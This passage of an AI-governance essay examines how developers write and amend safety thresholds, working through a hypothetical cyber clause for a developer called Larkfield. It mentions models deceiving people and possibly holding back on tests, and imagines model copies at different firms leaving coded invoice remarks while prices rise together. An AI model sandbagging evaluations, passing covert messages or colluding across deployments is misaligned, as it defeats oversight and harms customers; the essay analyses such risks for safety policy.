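| Astra shows dangerous cyber skills | Safeguards before release | Monitoring during tests, but nothing for release |
| Contractors use models without classifiers | No help, since nobody knew of the gap | No help |

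The exercise shows that a developer needs both rules, and something else for the contractors, but it cannot show that the rules are good enough. Even if a rule would have caught all five past events, it could still miss up to 45% of such events, at 95% confidence. A developer can also tailor its rules so closely to known incidents that they fit nothing else, and it can replay only the incidents that somebody noticed.

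Replaying is also a good way to classify amendments. The developer applies the old and new wording to the same set of real and invented cases. If the new wording requires less in any of them, or requires it later, the change is a relaxation, whatever the developer calls it. The April clarification of Anthropic's research threshold would count as a relaxation because of the case in which productivity doubles but progress does not.

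Some people who favour a pause propose a more radical version, the retroactive if-then commitment. They ask what a sensible person would have promised in 2020. One example is a promise to stop if AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done both in experiments. These advocates argue that developers should act as if they had made the promise and stop until researchers agree on adequate safeguards.

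The test helps keep people from gradually getting used to alarming results. But nobody made these promises, and people who imagine them today already know which ones the models would break. Some of the promises would also have been mistaken if people had made them in 2020, as Anthropic's early threshold for models that can copy themselves turned out to be.

Developers' old frameworks are a better basis for the test than hypothetical promises. Once a year, a developer could apply every earlier version to its newest model and explain each difference. For example, Anthropic's November 2026 declaration would probably have led to a pause under its May 2025 policy. A reader who saw only the latest version would not know how much milder the consequences had become.

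### A worked clause

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is writing the part of its framework that deals with cyberattacks. It might settle on this:

| Part | Larkfield's clause |
|---|---|
| Danger | A model that can break into well-defended networks, with or without a person directing it, at any stage from training to release |
| Measure | 30 attempts on practice networks that an outside tester builds and monitors, with the model's safeguards off, every three months and before any new use |
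| Threshold | Met unless the tester is 95% confident that the model succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts. After a single success, the tester may run one more set of 30 and count both |
| Minimum response | Within 24 hours: no release, no unmonitored use, two people to approve any access to the weights, and a warning to the national cybersecurity agency |
| End of the response | The tester finds that the threshold is not met after all or, with the safeguards on, fails in 30 attempts to get the model to break in |
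| Decider | The tester decides whether the model meets the threshold. Larkfield's safety officer may add restrictions but not lift them |
| Surprises | Within three days of a result or incident that staff had not forecast, the safety officer decides whether to restrict the model and publishes the reasons |
| Review date | The clause expires after six months. Until Larkfield renews it, every new model counts as over the threshold |
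| Rule for change | Stricter wording applies at once. Looser wording needs 60 days' public notice, a replay against past cases, the tester's published opinion and the board's approval, and never applies to a model already in testing |

The threshold is strict because Larkfield wants time to respond before attacks become reliable. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails all 30 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so 9.5% is the upper limit, at 95% confidence, for a model with no successes, and that model passes. One success raises the limit to about 15%, and the model doesn't pass. The calculation holds only if the model is trying. If the tester sees signs that it recognises the test and is holding back, the tester cannot be confident in the result, and the threshold counts as met.

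Larkfield's next model breaks in 12 times out of 30, which clearly crosses the threshold. The tester reports the result, and the restrictions begin the next day without a meeting. A week later a rival releases a similar model, and Larkfield's head of sales asks for an exception. The safety officer has no power to grant one. The board could loosen or delete the clause, but the change would take 60 days and would not cover this model. If Larkfield wants an escape clause for careless rivals, of the kind at issue in the dispute over Anthropic's promise to pause, it has to write one in advance. The board could ignore its own rule, but in California Larkfield would then face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its published framework. That is small compared with the lost sales, so Larkfield's reputation and its own staff would probably restrain the board more than the law would.

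Suppose instead that the model succeeds once in 30 attempts, and the tester finds that someone left a password exposed on the practice network. Larkfield's engineers want to disregard the result. Under the clause, it counts as a crossing for now, so the restrictions begin while the tester repairs the network and runs the second set. If the model fails all 30 new attempts, its record is one success in 60, the upper limit drops below 8%, and the restrictions end without anyone having to decide whether the password explained the success.

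The limit of one repeat matters. A model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 4% chance of failing all 30 attempts in a set. If Larkfield could keep ordering new sets and use the best one, the chance of getting at least one set with no successes would rise to about 20% over five sets. With a single repeat and both sets counted, the same model passes just under 5% of the time.

The last case is a danger that Larkfield has not listed. Several competing wholesalers use its model to handle their orders. A Larkfield employee reading a random sample of logs notices that copies of the model at different firms have been leaving each other coded remarks on invoices, and that the firms' prices have risen together. Nobody told the copies to do this, and they have not broken into anything, so the cyber threshold does not apply. But Larkfield's staff had forecast that copies at different customers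 would have no contact, so this counts as a surprise, and the safety officer has three days to act. She stops the model from writing free text on invoices, warns the customers and publishes her reasons. Larkfield then adds price-fixing to its list of dangers to watch, puts someone in charge of it and sets a date for deciding whether it needs its own threshold. All of this depends on Larkfield paying someone to read logs from work it considered safe.
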